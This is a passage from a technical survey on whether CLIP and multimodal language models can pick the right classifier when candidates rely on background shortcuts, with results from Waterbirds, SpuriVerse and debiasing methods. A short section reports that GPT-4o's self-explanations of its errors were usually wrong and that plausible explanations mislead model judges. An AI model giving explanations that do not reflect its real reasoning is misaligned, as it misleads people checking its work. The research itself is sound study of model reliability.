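Kim and colleagues then replaced CLIP's scores with LLaVA's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the object has a particular kind of bill. LLaVA answered yes far too often. It found 92% of the features that the annotations listed, but only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. Even so, a classifier trained on its answers reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% for one trained on human annotations. The gap in average accuracy was larger, at 83.8% against 98.4%. These results are better than most of the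 zero-shot CLIP results on Waterbirds, but the classifier learned from the dataset's labels, which a selector doesn't have.

Kim and colleagues inspected LLaVA's mistakes and found that it often confused the background with the object. In a task on letter openers and can openers, LLaVA was asked whether the object was made of wood, and it frequently got this wrong when the object was lying on a wooden table. Asking about a part or a material instead of the class therefore doesn't guarantee an answer about the object.

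### Judging whether one answer is right

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, ask when to believe an answer that CLIP has already given. Their method, TrustVLM, compares the image with reference photographs:

1. Average the embeddings of a few labelled photographs of each class $c$, 16 by default, to make a prototype $P_c$. These embeddings can come from a different encoder. The best results overall used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.
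2. Have CLIP classify a new image $x$ as usual. Call its answer $\hat y$ and its probability for that answer $p(\hat y\mid x)$.
3. Measure how similar the image's embedding $E_x$ is to the prototype of the class CLIP chose.
4. Add the two numbers to get a confidence score:

$$\kappa(x)=p(\hat y\mid x)+\cos(E_x,P_{\hat y})$$

If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the photograph should look unlike the reference seaplanes, and the score should fall.

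Dong and colleagues measured how often a correct answer receives a higher score than an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. Averaged over ten ordinary datasets, the figure was 82.20% for CLIP's own probability and 86.98% for TrustVLM. On Waterbirds, it was 76.65% for CLIP and 79.80% for TrustVLM. These Waterbirds results used references from the test set, which has an even mix of backgrounds. TrustVLM's advantage shrank when the references came from the biased training set.

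A simplified calculation shows why. Treat each embedding as the sum of a bird part and a background part that are at right angles, with squared lengths $B$ and $G$. Assume that the two kinds of bird are also at right angles to each other, as are the two backgrounds, and ignore the rescaling in the cosine. A waterbird on land then has these similarities to the prototypes:

| References | Waterbird prototype | Landbird prototype |
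|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds evenly mixed | $B+0.5G$ | $0.5G$ |
| 95% on the matching background | $B+0.05G$ | $0.95G$ |

The correct prototype always wins by $B$ with mixed backgrounds, but its margin falls to $B-0.9G$ with the biased references. If bird and background have equal weight in the embedding, that is a tenth of $B$. If the background has slightly more weight, the wrong prototype wins. The problem can be worse in a small sample. With 16 training photographs of a class, there is a 44% chance that all of them show the matching background.

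Dong and colleagues found the same weakness on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. TrustVLM scored 79.17% when its reference images came from ImageNet-A, compared with 76.70% for CLIP's probability. It scored 75.87% with reference images from ordinary ImageNet, slightly below CLIP's probability at 76.07%.

Balanced references would help a selector, but they require labelled photographs from the new data. Sixteen photographs of each kind of bird from the Waterbirds test set would include about 16 conflict images. Someone with those labels could choose between the candidates directly, without CLIP.

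TrustVLM also differs from selection because it ranks the answers of one model and doesn't compare two. A selector could still use such a score to discard doubtful votes. At the threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's correct answers on Waterbirds, TrustVLM also keeps 76.57% of the incorrect ones. If the same rates held on the disagreement set, the agreement rate after discarding would be

$$q'=\frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q+0.7657\,(1-q)}$$

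This would raise $q$ from 0.48 to 0.53, enough to correct the choice, but would raise a $q$ of 0.40 to only 0.45. These estimates are probably optimistic. CLIP's mistakes on Waterbirds are mostly on conflict images, so a score that only detected unusual pairings of bird and background would be good at finding mistakes in the whole test set, but no help within a disagreement set made up of such pairings.

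In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues come closer to comparing two classifiers. They use a language model to list features that define each class, such as a snout for a dog. They then use CLIP to build a second version of the classifier that relies on those features, and treat disagreement between the two versions as a sign that the original has failed. They report that this detects failures better than earlier methods, including on benchmarks with shortcuts.

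The method assumes that the version built with CLIP is the better one, which a selector would need to establish. It can also miss failures caused by a shared shortcut. If the background affects CLIP's scores for the defining features, as the Waterbirds experiment suggests it might, both versions could mislabel the same duck in a forest. The method would then report no failure because the two versions agree.

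### Multimodal language models and misleading cues

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for multimodal language models from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o incorrectly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four public collections. The researchers asked it which errors came from a misleading cue and what the cue was, which left 1,717 cases. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

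To check that the cue caused the error, they generated ten pictures of each scene with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. For example, if a model had answered that the weather was rainy because someone was holding an umbrella, they generated sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

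They then tested 15 models on the original photographs, the generated pictures that contain the cue, and ordinary questions drawn at random from the same collections. These are the results for nine of them:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.06% | 51.45% | 82.02% |
| o3 | 29.03% | 50.00% | 85.48% |
| GPT-4o | 15.32% | 47.02% | 82.74% |
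| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10% | 42.90% | 78.79% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.90% | 42.58% | 73.06% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.90% | 42.42% | 77.58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42% | 37.42% | 78.79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16% | 34.60% | 80.56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.77% | 23.39% | 73.55% |
| Guessing | 40.70% | 40.70% | 40.70% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, and eight did so on the generated pictures. A model that simply couldn't interpret the images would score about the same as guessing. Scores well below that suggest that something biased the models towards particular wrong answers.

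The scores on the original photographs exaggerate the problem, because Yang and colleagues chose photographs that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o would have scored zero if it had repeated all its earlier answers. It ties for last place on these photographs but comes third of the 15 models on the generated pictures, which it hadn't already got wrong. This selection affects other models less, but it still lowers their scores, because a question that GPT-4o gets wrong is more likely than average to be difficult or to have a faulty answer key.

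The generated pictures are a fairer test, though chance affects their selection too. With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right half the time regardless of the cue would show a drop of 30 points or more in 13% of cases. With three such models whose errors are unrelated, about a third of the cases in which the cue had no effect would still be selected. The ordinary questions are also an imperfect comparison because they are about different scenes, and using the generated pictures without the cue would isolate its effect better.

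These questions differ from selection in that they cover many subjects, such as weather and actions, and offer no candidate classifiers to choose between. The cases are also rare, as the 124 that survived make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. A selector would still meet them often, because a disagreement set consists largely of such cases. If one candidate always answered correctly on the generated pictures, the other always followed the cue, and so did every mistake by the selector, o4-mini would narrowly choose the right candidate, o3 would tie, and the other 13 models would choose wrongly. In practice the results would be better, because some mistakes would match neither candidate.

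All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so it would be wrong to apply their scores to current models. The same is true of CLIP's scores, because a multimodal language model did much better on the sticky-note test than the CLIP encoder it is built on.

### Warnings and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of prompting three of the models. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step before answering. In the other, they warned it that the image might contain misleading features, without naming the cue, and asked it to describe those features first and then answer without relying on them. Each cell gives accuracy with a direct question, with step-by-step reasoning and with the warning, in that order.

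| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1%, 25.0%, 41.9% | 42.9%, 48.4%, 58.1% | 80.5%, 77.7%, 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5%, 33.1%, 50.0% | 29.8%, 38.2%, 52.5% | 69.6%, 70.5%, 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37.9%, 37.9%, 51.6% | 41.8%, 48.8%, 56.9% | 70.2%, 74.7%, 72.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning added five to eight points on the generated pictures. On the original photographs, it helped only GPT-4o. Part of that gain probably comes from choosing questions GPT-4o had failed, since almost any change in procedure would correct some of those answers.

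The warning helped more. It raised all three models' accuracy on the generated pictures from below one half to above it, while changing accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two points, so the models weren't simply rejecting the obvious answer every time. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. That is fair for a model that has to answer every question correctly, but a selector can be much less accurate and still be useful.

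The size of these gains is uncertain because Llama's accuracy on the generated pictures, when it was asked a direct question, is 29.8% here but 42.6% in the comparison of 15 models. If the higher figure is the baseline, step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy and the warning raised it by 10 points instead of 23.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two of the models on some of the cases and tested them on cues not in the training set. The table gives accuracy on the original photographs for those cues and on ordinary questions.

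| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

After training on the generated pictures, both models scored at least 11 points higher on the misleading questions than on the ordinary ones, even though the misleading ones had been much harder before. Yang and colleagues infer that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts there. But a model that only ignored the cues should do about equally well on both kinds of question.

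A simpler explanation is that the models learned to reject the answer suggested by the most obvious cue. That cue was always misleading in that training set, so this rule always worked. Adding ordinary questions to the training set made the rule less reliable, and the results moved in the direction this explanation predicts.

### Is a selector that gives reasons safer?

Unlike CLIP, a multimodal language model can explain its choice. Reasoning in words before answering helped only a little in SpuriVerse unless the prompt also warned about misleading cues. An explanation could still be useful if it let a person see when the model had relied on the background.

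A model's stated reason for its answer is useful only if it is the real one. Yang and colleagues' selection process gives some reason to doubt that it is. GPT-4o named a misleading cue for 1,717 of its mistakes, and reviewers rejected nearly nine in ten of these cases. The prompt encouraged such claims by stating that the error was probably due to a spurious correlation, and some of the rejected questions may have had other faults. Still, anyone who relied on GPT-4o's explanations would usually have been misled about why it made the mistakes.

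Yang and colleagues raise a related objection to MM-SpuBench, an earlier benchmark that asks a model which feature best identifies an object. A model may name a background feature while using the object itself to recognise it. The reverse is just as possible and is worse for someone checking a selector, which could mention the bird's bill but have based its decision on the water.

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tests whether the answers of five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, follow from the evidence the models have listed. One task asks about an object in an image that may contain several objects fitting the description. A model should give a single answer only if exactly one object fits, and otherwise list them all or ask which one the user means. The test counts how often the model gives a single answer anyway. The paper concludes in its subtitle that models perceive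 evidence but fail to act on it.

A selector with this weakness might write that a bird has webbed feet and is standing among trees, then answer "landbird". A careful reader could catch that mistake. LLaVA's mistake with the wooden table is harder to catch, because a model that mistakes the table's material for the object's will write that the opener is made of wood. That explanation mentions only the object, although the evidence came from the background, so a reader would need to see the photograph to notice the error.

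Explanations can also mislead another model that reads them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) covers 14 models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its title states its conclusion. If a second model reviews the selector's reasons, or the selector reads a written defence of each candidate, the candidate with the most convincing defence may win.

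*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to compare explanations of a classifier's individual predictions with a person's written description of what should define each class. This depends less on the model's ability to name the bird. The aim is to correct one classifier, but the same comparison could help choose between two. A model that would itself misclassify a duck in a forest as a landbird might still detect that one candidate had relied on the trees. However, it would need to distinguish the object from its surroundings, which LLaVA failed to do with the wooden table.

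## How can a shared shortcut be detected or weakened?

A person can detect a shared shortcut by labelling a few dozen images from the disagreement set, and can weaken it by rewording the selector's prompts, editing its internal features or hiding the background. Some of these changes raise CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 50%, which guarantees the right choice between perfect candidates. But most of them require knowing enough about the shortcut to identify the right classifier without a selector.

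### Measuring the agreement rate with human labels

To estimate $q$, someone can label random images from the disagreement set and count how often the selector is right. If $q$ is 0.7, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the selector is right on half or fewer of 38 images at no more than

$$\exp(-2\times38\times0.2^2)\approx0.048$$

By symmetry, a selector with a $q$ of 0.3 has at most the same chance of looking right on a majority of the images. The bound is cautious, since 17 images are enough under an exact binomial calculation. At a $q$ of 0.6, the bound requires 150 images.

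The auditor doesn't know $q$ in advance and has to infer it from the count. If the selector is right on 27 of the 38 images, the auditor can be fairly confident that $q$ is above one half, because a $q$ of one half or lower would produce a count that high less than 5% of the time.

The same labels could be used to choose the classifier directly, though. One labelled conflict image is enough with perfect candidates, and Lee and colleagues used 16 labels with real candidates. An audit saves labels only if the same selector will judge several pairs of candidates. If direct choice takes 16 labels per pair, a 38-label audit needs fewer labels in total once there are three pairs.

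Reusing the selector is safe only while $q$ stays on the same side of one half, and $q$ depends on the prompts, the shortcut and the mix of images. For example, the ResNet-50 CLIP model that Yang, Nushi and colleagues tested could pass an audit on a pool of mostly waterbirds and then choose the wrong classifier on the Waterbirds test set. Auditing the two conflict groups separately avoids this problem. If the selector is right on 70% of each group, 47 labels per group keep the combined risk of a misleading result below 5%.

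### Naming the shortcut in the prompt

If someone suspects a particular shortcut, the easiest remedy is to mention it in the class descriptions. Păduraru and colleagues wrote several descriptions for each class, of the form "a photo of a [class] in the [shortcut]", and scored the class by whichever description matched the image best. The landbird class then has a description that fits a landbird on water, so a water background no longer raises only the waterbird score.

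Adding "ocean" to both class descriptions works only because of how CLIP's text encoder combines words. If the encoder added a fixed vector for "ocean" to each description, both scores would rise equally and the choice would stay the same. The benefit therefore depends on the wording and is hard to predict.

On Waterbirds, using the names of shortcuts that BEE found in a trained classifier's weights raised worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3%. Shortcut names from three other methods raised it to between 46.1% and 48.1%. On CelebA, BEE's names made almost no difference (72.8% to 73.1%), and those from one of the other methods lowered accuracy to 50.6%.

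A worst-group accuracy of 50.3% is too close to one half to settle whether $q$ is above that threshold for every mix of images. Even if the worst group is the larger conflict group, with 2,255 images, the standard error is about one percentage point. BEE doesn't need background labels, but it does need a classifier trained on the dataset's class labels. The prompts were therefore tested on the same shortcut that BEE had found in that dataset.

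### CLIP's descriptions contain the background too

Correcting CLIP with words assumes that a word such as "water" refers only to the water. Dai and Joshi (2024) found evidence against this in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*. They compared descriptions of animals with landscape pictures that didn't contain those animals, using 800 to 1,000 pictures of each landscape. "A photo of a camel" matched deserts better than pastures, while "a photo of a cow" matched pastures better. The same happened when they compared descriptions of landscapes with pictures of animals. They found no similar difference between forests and deserts for "a photo of a dog", so the problem varies between concepts.

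Similarities between text and image embeddings can't by themselves establish the conclusion that the text embeddings are contaminated by things the text doesn't mention, because the contamination could equally be in the image embeddings. If CLIP represents a desert partly as a place where camels live, an image of an empty desert will match "camel" even if the text embedding is clean.

A second experiment tests the text more directly. It removes the background from an image's embedding $v$ by projection. For a background vector $b$ of length 1,

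$$v'=v-(b\cdot v)\,b$$

The vector $b$ can come from a description of the background or from a picture of it. Projection lowers the score of class $y$ by $(b\cdot v)(b\cdot t_y)$, where $t_y$ is the embedding of the class description. For a picture of a duck in a forest, projection helps if the forest vector is closer to "landbird" than to "waterbird", because it then lowers the landbird score more. But if the vector for water also encodes features of waterbirds, removing it from a picture of a duck on a lake also removes some of the information that identifies the duck as a waterbird.

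These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for two CLIP models:

| What was removed from the image embedding | Vision transformer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.67% | 36.14% |
| Text for the kind of background (land or water) | 17.45% | 26.64% |
| Text for the specific scene, such as a lake | 46.57% | 44.24% |
| A random picture of a scene | 42.68% | 48.29% |
| A picture of the same kind of background | 54.83% | 66.82% |
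| A picture of the same specific scene | 57.94% | 71.34% |
| The exact background in the image | 55.45% | 75.23% |

Pictures worked better than text at the same level of detail, as Dai and Joshi's explanation predicts. But contamination can't be the whole explanation. It should affect "lake" as well as the more general word for water, yet removing the specific text helped, while removing the general text roughly halved the vision transformer's accuracy. Someone without labelled conflict images couldn't know which wording to use.

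Removing a picture of the right kind of background moved both models above 50%. But this requires knowing the kind of background in every image. Someone who knows that can identify the background classifier by checking which candidate's answers follow the backgrounds.

### Editing CLIP's internal features

Other methods switch off the parts of CLIP that carry the shortcut. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model to split the layer's output into 49,152 features. They compared training images with and without the shortcut and zeroed the features that were more active when it was present. They used accuracy on the validation groups to set the threshold for this difference in activity.

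On Waterbirds, editing the best of twelve layers raised worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 24.61%. These percentages match a group of 642 images, so the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, and the edit corrected 14 of its images. If those images showed waterbirds on land, correcting them raised $q$ by only 0.005. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, so $q$ may have gained more from landbirds on water.

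A looser rule, which allowed other groups to lose up to four points, raised worst-group accuracy to 36.6%, with 91 more waterbirds classified correctly. But a four-point loss among landbirds on water would misclassify 90 more images, so worst-group accuracy can improve substantially while $q$ stays the same and the selector's choice gets no better.

The same method worked better against misleading text in images. It raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. The researchers could also create examples of this shortcut by writing words on ordinary pictures, so nobody had to label which images contained it.

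Removing a feature can harm predictions on images that never contained the shortcut. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured this by deleting one concept at a time from the output of the DINOv2 image encoder. One standard way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average embedding of images without the concept from the average of those with it. On CelebA, deleting that direction changed accuracy on images without the concept by 15.3 points, compared with 0.02 points when a linear classifier supplied the direction. Both methods needed examples with and without the concept, typically 500 of each.

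### Correcting attention heads

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, edited individual attention heads. The output of a vision transformer is approximately a sum of contributions from its heads and other components, so they could calculate how much each head favours one class over the other. Their method has four steps:

1. Take conflict images with known labels and separate those that CLIP gets right from those it gets wrong.
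2. For each image, find the head with the largest contribution to the difference between the two class scores.
3. Treat heads that appear more often in the wrong answers as carrying the shortcut, and heads that appear more often in the right answers as carrying the bird.
4. Replace the output of the shortcut heads with its average over the dataset, and strengthen the bird heads along directions that separate the two classes. These directions come from descriptions written by GPT-4o.

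In Waterbirds, the shortcut head mainly linked the background to the type of bird, and a different head represented the background itself. Switching off the shortcut head harmed CLIP's ability to recognise the background much less than switching off the background head did.

The table compares this method with three others that don't retrain the model. The Waterbirds columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last column shows accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs.

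| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-H/14 | CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% | 66.1% |
| Adjusting the text embeddings (Ortho-Cali) | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% | 60.0% |
| Adjusting the whole image embedding (Roboshot) | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 65.8% |
| Choosing heads by hand from text descriptions (TextSpan) | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
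| Correcting heads (Yeo and colleagues) | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 66.3% |

Correcting the heads raised all three models well above 50% on Waterbirds, so each would choose the bird classifier whatever the mix of conflict images. Adjusting the text worked almost as well for the ViT-L/14 but reduced the ViT-H/14 to 18.1%, so a correction that works on one CLIP model can make another choose the wrong classifier.

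The results on CounterAnimal are much weaker. Yeo and colleagues reused the heads they had found on Waterbirds, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Part of CounterAnimal's difficulty is unrelated to backgrounds, but removing the backgrounds narrowed one ViT-L/14's gap between easy and hard photographs by far more than 1.1 points. The heads that link water with waterbirds seem to account for little of CLIP's reliance on other backgrounds.

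The method also needs labelled conflict images. Yeo and colleagues list 240, which is also the number of exceptions in the original Waterbirds training set, but Waterbirds-CC has none. They report that a fifth of the labels was enough, which would be about 48 conflict images. Lee and colleagues needed a third as many labels to choose a classifier directly.

Using GPT-4o carries a further risk. Yeo and colleagues give "water background" and "land background" as an example of the differences it listed between waterbirds and landbirds. Strengthening the bird heads in that direction could bring back some of the shortcut.

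### Asking CLIP about the background instead

CLIP may be better at identifying the shortcut than the intended concept. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had CLIP label the backgrounds in Waterbirds with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for the ViT-L/14 and 68.1% for the ResNet-50. When the same models labelled the birds, it was 43.2% and 40.0%.

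These figures suggest that the vote could be reversed. CLIP would label the background of each image in the disagreement set, and the vote would reject the candidate that agrees with those labels more often. If CLIP labels at least 72.0% of backgrounds correctly in each conflict group, it will agree with a perfect background classifier on at least that share of the disagreement set, and the vote will correctly reject that classifier.

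The reversed vote is also less affected by the bird classifier's mistakes. If the bird classifier mislabels a duck on a lake, the usual vote will probably count against the bird classifier. In the reversed vote, CLIP's answer of "water" matches the background classifier's answer, which counts towards rejecting the background classifier.

This is an inference from Jiang and colleagues' results, since they used the background labels to train a model, not to choose between two. It also depends on knowing the right shortcut. If one candidate relies on branches near the bird, asking about land and water may not reveal this. Rejecting the background classifier also doesn't show that the other candidate has learned to recognise birds.

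### Hiding the background

Someone who knows where the object is can hide everything else from the selector, even without knowing which part of the background is misleading. The candidate classifiers should still receive the original images, because hiding the background from them too could remove the disagreement that the selector is supposed to settle.

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing the background could reverse the selector's choice. When CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on beaches. Accuracy rose to 90% after a segmentation model isolated the spider from its background. If CLIP were choosing between a classifier that recognised the animals and one that recognised their usual settings, its vote on these images would switch from the second classifier to the first.

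Rubinstein and colleagues got their best results with OCCAM, their background-removal method, by using the correct label to choose which region to keep, which a selector can't do. The table shows how much the choice of region affects results for CLIP's ViT-L/14. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are worst-group accuracies.

| How the region was chosen | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
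|---|---|---|---|---|
| No region, original image | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Highest probability from one CLIP model | 78.6% | – | – | – |
| Greatest average certainty of five CLIP models | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Highest probability for the correct label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| True outline of the bird | 96.7% | – | – | – |

Selecting the region that one CLIP model classified with the most confidence lowered accuracy on Waterbirds. A likely reason is that CLIP can confidently classify a patch of forest as a landbird, in which case the shortcut determines which region is treated as the object. Using five models raised accuracy on three of the datasets but lowered it on ImageNet-9. When Rubinstein and colleagues tested how well these rules found the object in ordinary ImageNet pictures, the five-model rule scored 89.6% and the rule that used the correct label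 scored 90.1%. This test therefore did not reveal the nine-point difference between the two rules on Waterbirds.

On Waterbirds, masking also wasn't needed to get the choice right, because the unmasked model was already far above 50% on every group.

Segmentation can fail in predictable ways. OCCAM discards any region that covers less than 0.1% of the image, has more than 30 separate pieces, or covers at least six of eight points around the image's edge. These rules remove noise and backgrounds, but they could also remove a distant bird, a bird seen through dense reeds, or a close-up that fills the frame. The selector would then evaluate some other part of the picture.

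Masking is also the wrong remedy when the context is part of the concept. If a classifier is supposed to recognise flooded houses, hiding the water makes a flooded house look like any other house. Masking also doesn't remove shortcuts inside the object's outline, such as a word printed on the object or a tint over the whole photograph.

Someone who can locate the objects in the training images may not need a selector. They can grey out the backgrounds and compare the candidate classifiers' accuracy, since the images are already labelled. A classifier that relies on the background should do much worse than one that doesn't. Both may lose some accuracy because they haven't seen grey backgrounds before, so the difference between their scores matters more than either score alone.

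### Methods that claim to need no annotations

Jiang and colleagues describe their method as working "without annotations" because nobody labels the background of each image. Someone still has to name the shortcut, though, and the method trains on the dataset's class labels.

It uses CLIP's background labels to sort the training images into four groups. It then adjusts the wording of the class descriptions, represented as vectors that training can change, while leaving CLIP's image and text encoders fixed. Small groups and groups with low accuracy receive more weight:

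$$w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big(\eta(1-\bar p_g)\big)$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, $\bar p_g$ is the average probability the model gives the correct class, and $\eta$ controls the extra weight on difficult groups. This raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 43.2% to 86.5%.

The gain probably depends on the 240 exceptions in the training set. If every waterbird were on water, which is when people most need a selector, a group labelled "waterbird on land" could contain only images whose background CLIP had misread. The method would give those images extra weight, although they contain no evidence that separates the bird from the background.

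Training a selector on the candidates' data can also give it their shortcut, as fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds did. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary prompt tuning, which adjusts the descriptions without weighting the groups, lowered the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 82.9% to 23.9%. Before tuning, this model would have chosen the hair-colour classifier over the gender classifier, but afterwards it might not.

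Ma and colleagues avoid training labels by adjusting the descriptions separately for each test image. Their method makes extra images that shouldn't determine the class. These can be the background alone, small patches of the original image, or pictures from an unrelated dataset, such as aircraft when the task is to classify birds. It then changes the descriptions until CLIP gives every class nearly the same probability on the extra images, and uses the new descriptions to classify the original. With two classes and an extra image $x_e$, the aim is

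$$\text{image}(x_e)\cdot(t_1-t_2)\approx0$$

so that the extra image no longer favours either description. This is similar to projecting out the background, but it changes the text instead of the image, and nobody has to name the shortcut.

Ma and colleagues report that the method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 25%. Using patches instead of the background avoids the need for a segmentation model and requires no information about the shortcut or the object. Some patches will contain part of the bird, so the method may also make CLIP less responsive to the bird. Ma and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the adjustment only discourages CLIP from relying on a single part of the image. The adjustment is useful for a selector only if it reduces CLIP's response to the background more than its response to the bird, and checking this requires some labelled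 conflict images.

### Panels of selectors

Another option is to take a vote among several selectors. This helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but CLIP models often learn from similar web images, so they may make the same mistakes. The correction for clustered images applies here too. If $k$ selectors have equally variable errors, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of each pair, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five selectors are equivalent to $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

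This calculation covers only the random part of the error. If every selector adds the same amount to the "landbird" score when the background is a forest, the average contains that amount too. A majority vote can make the problem worse. Suppose that five selectors each have a $q$ of 0.4 and their remaining mistakes are independent. The majority chooses the bird classifier on an image only if at least three of them do, which happens 32% of the time, so the panel's $q$ is 0.32, lower than each member's.

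Rubinstein and colleagues used a panel of this kind to choose regions, made up of five ViT-L/14 CLIP models trained on different datasets. On Waterbirds, the panel scored 8.2 points higher than the rule that used one model, but that rule also measured confidence differently, so the gain may not be due entirely to the panel. The panel's accuracy was still almost ten points lower than the accuracy with the true outline.

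A panel of selectors is more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting one. If two selectors vote on the same disagreement set between two classes and choose different classifiers, one of them must have a $q$ below one half. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 would disagree in this way on the Waterbirds conflict images. Their disagreement would be a reason to label a few images by hand, though two selectors that agree can also both be wrong.
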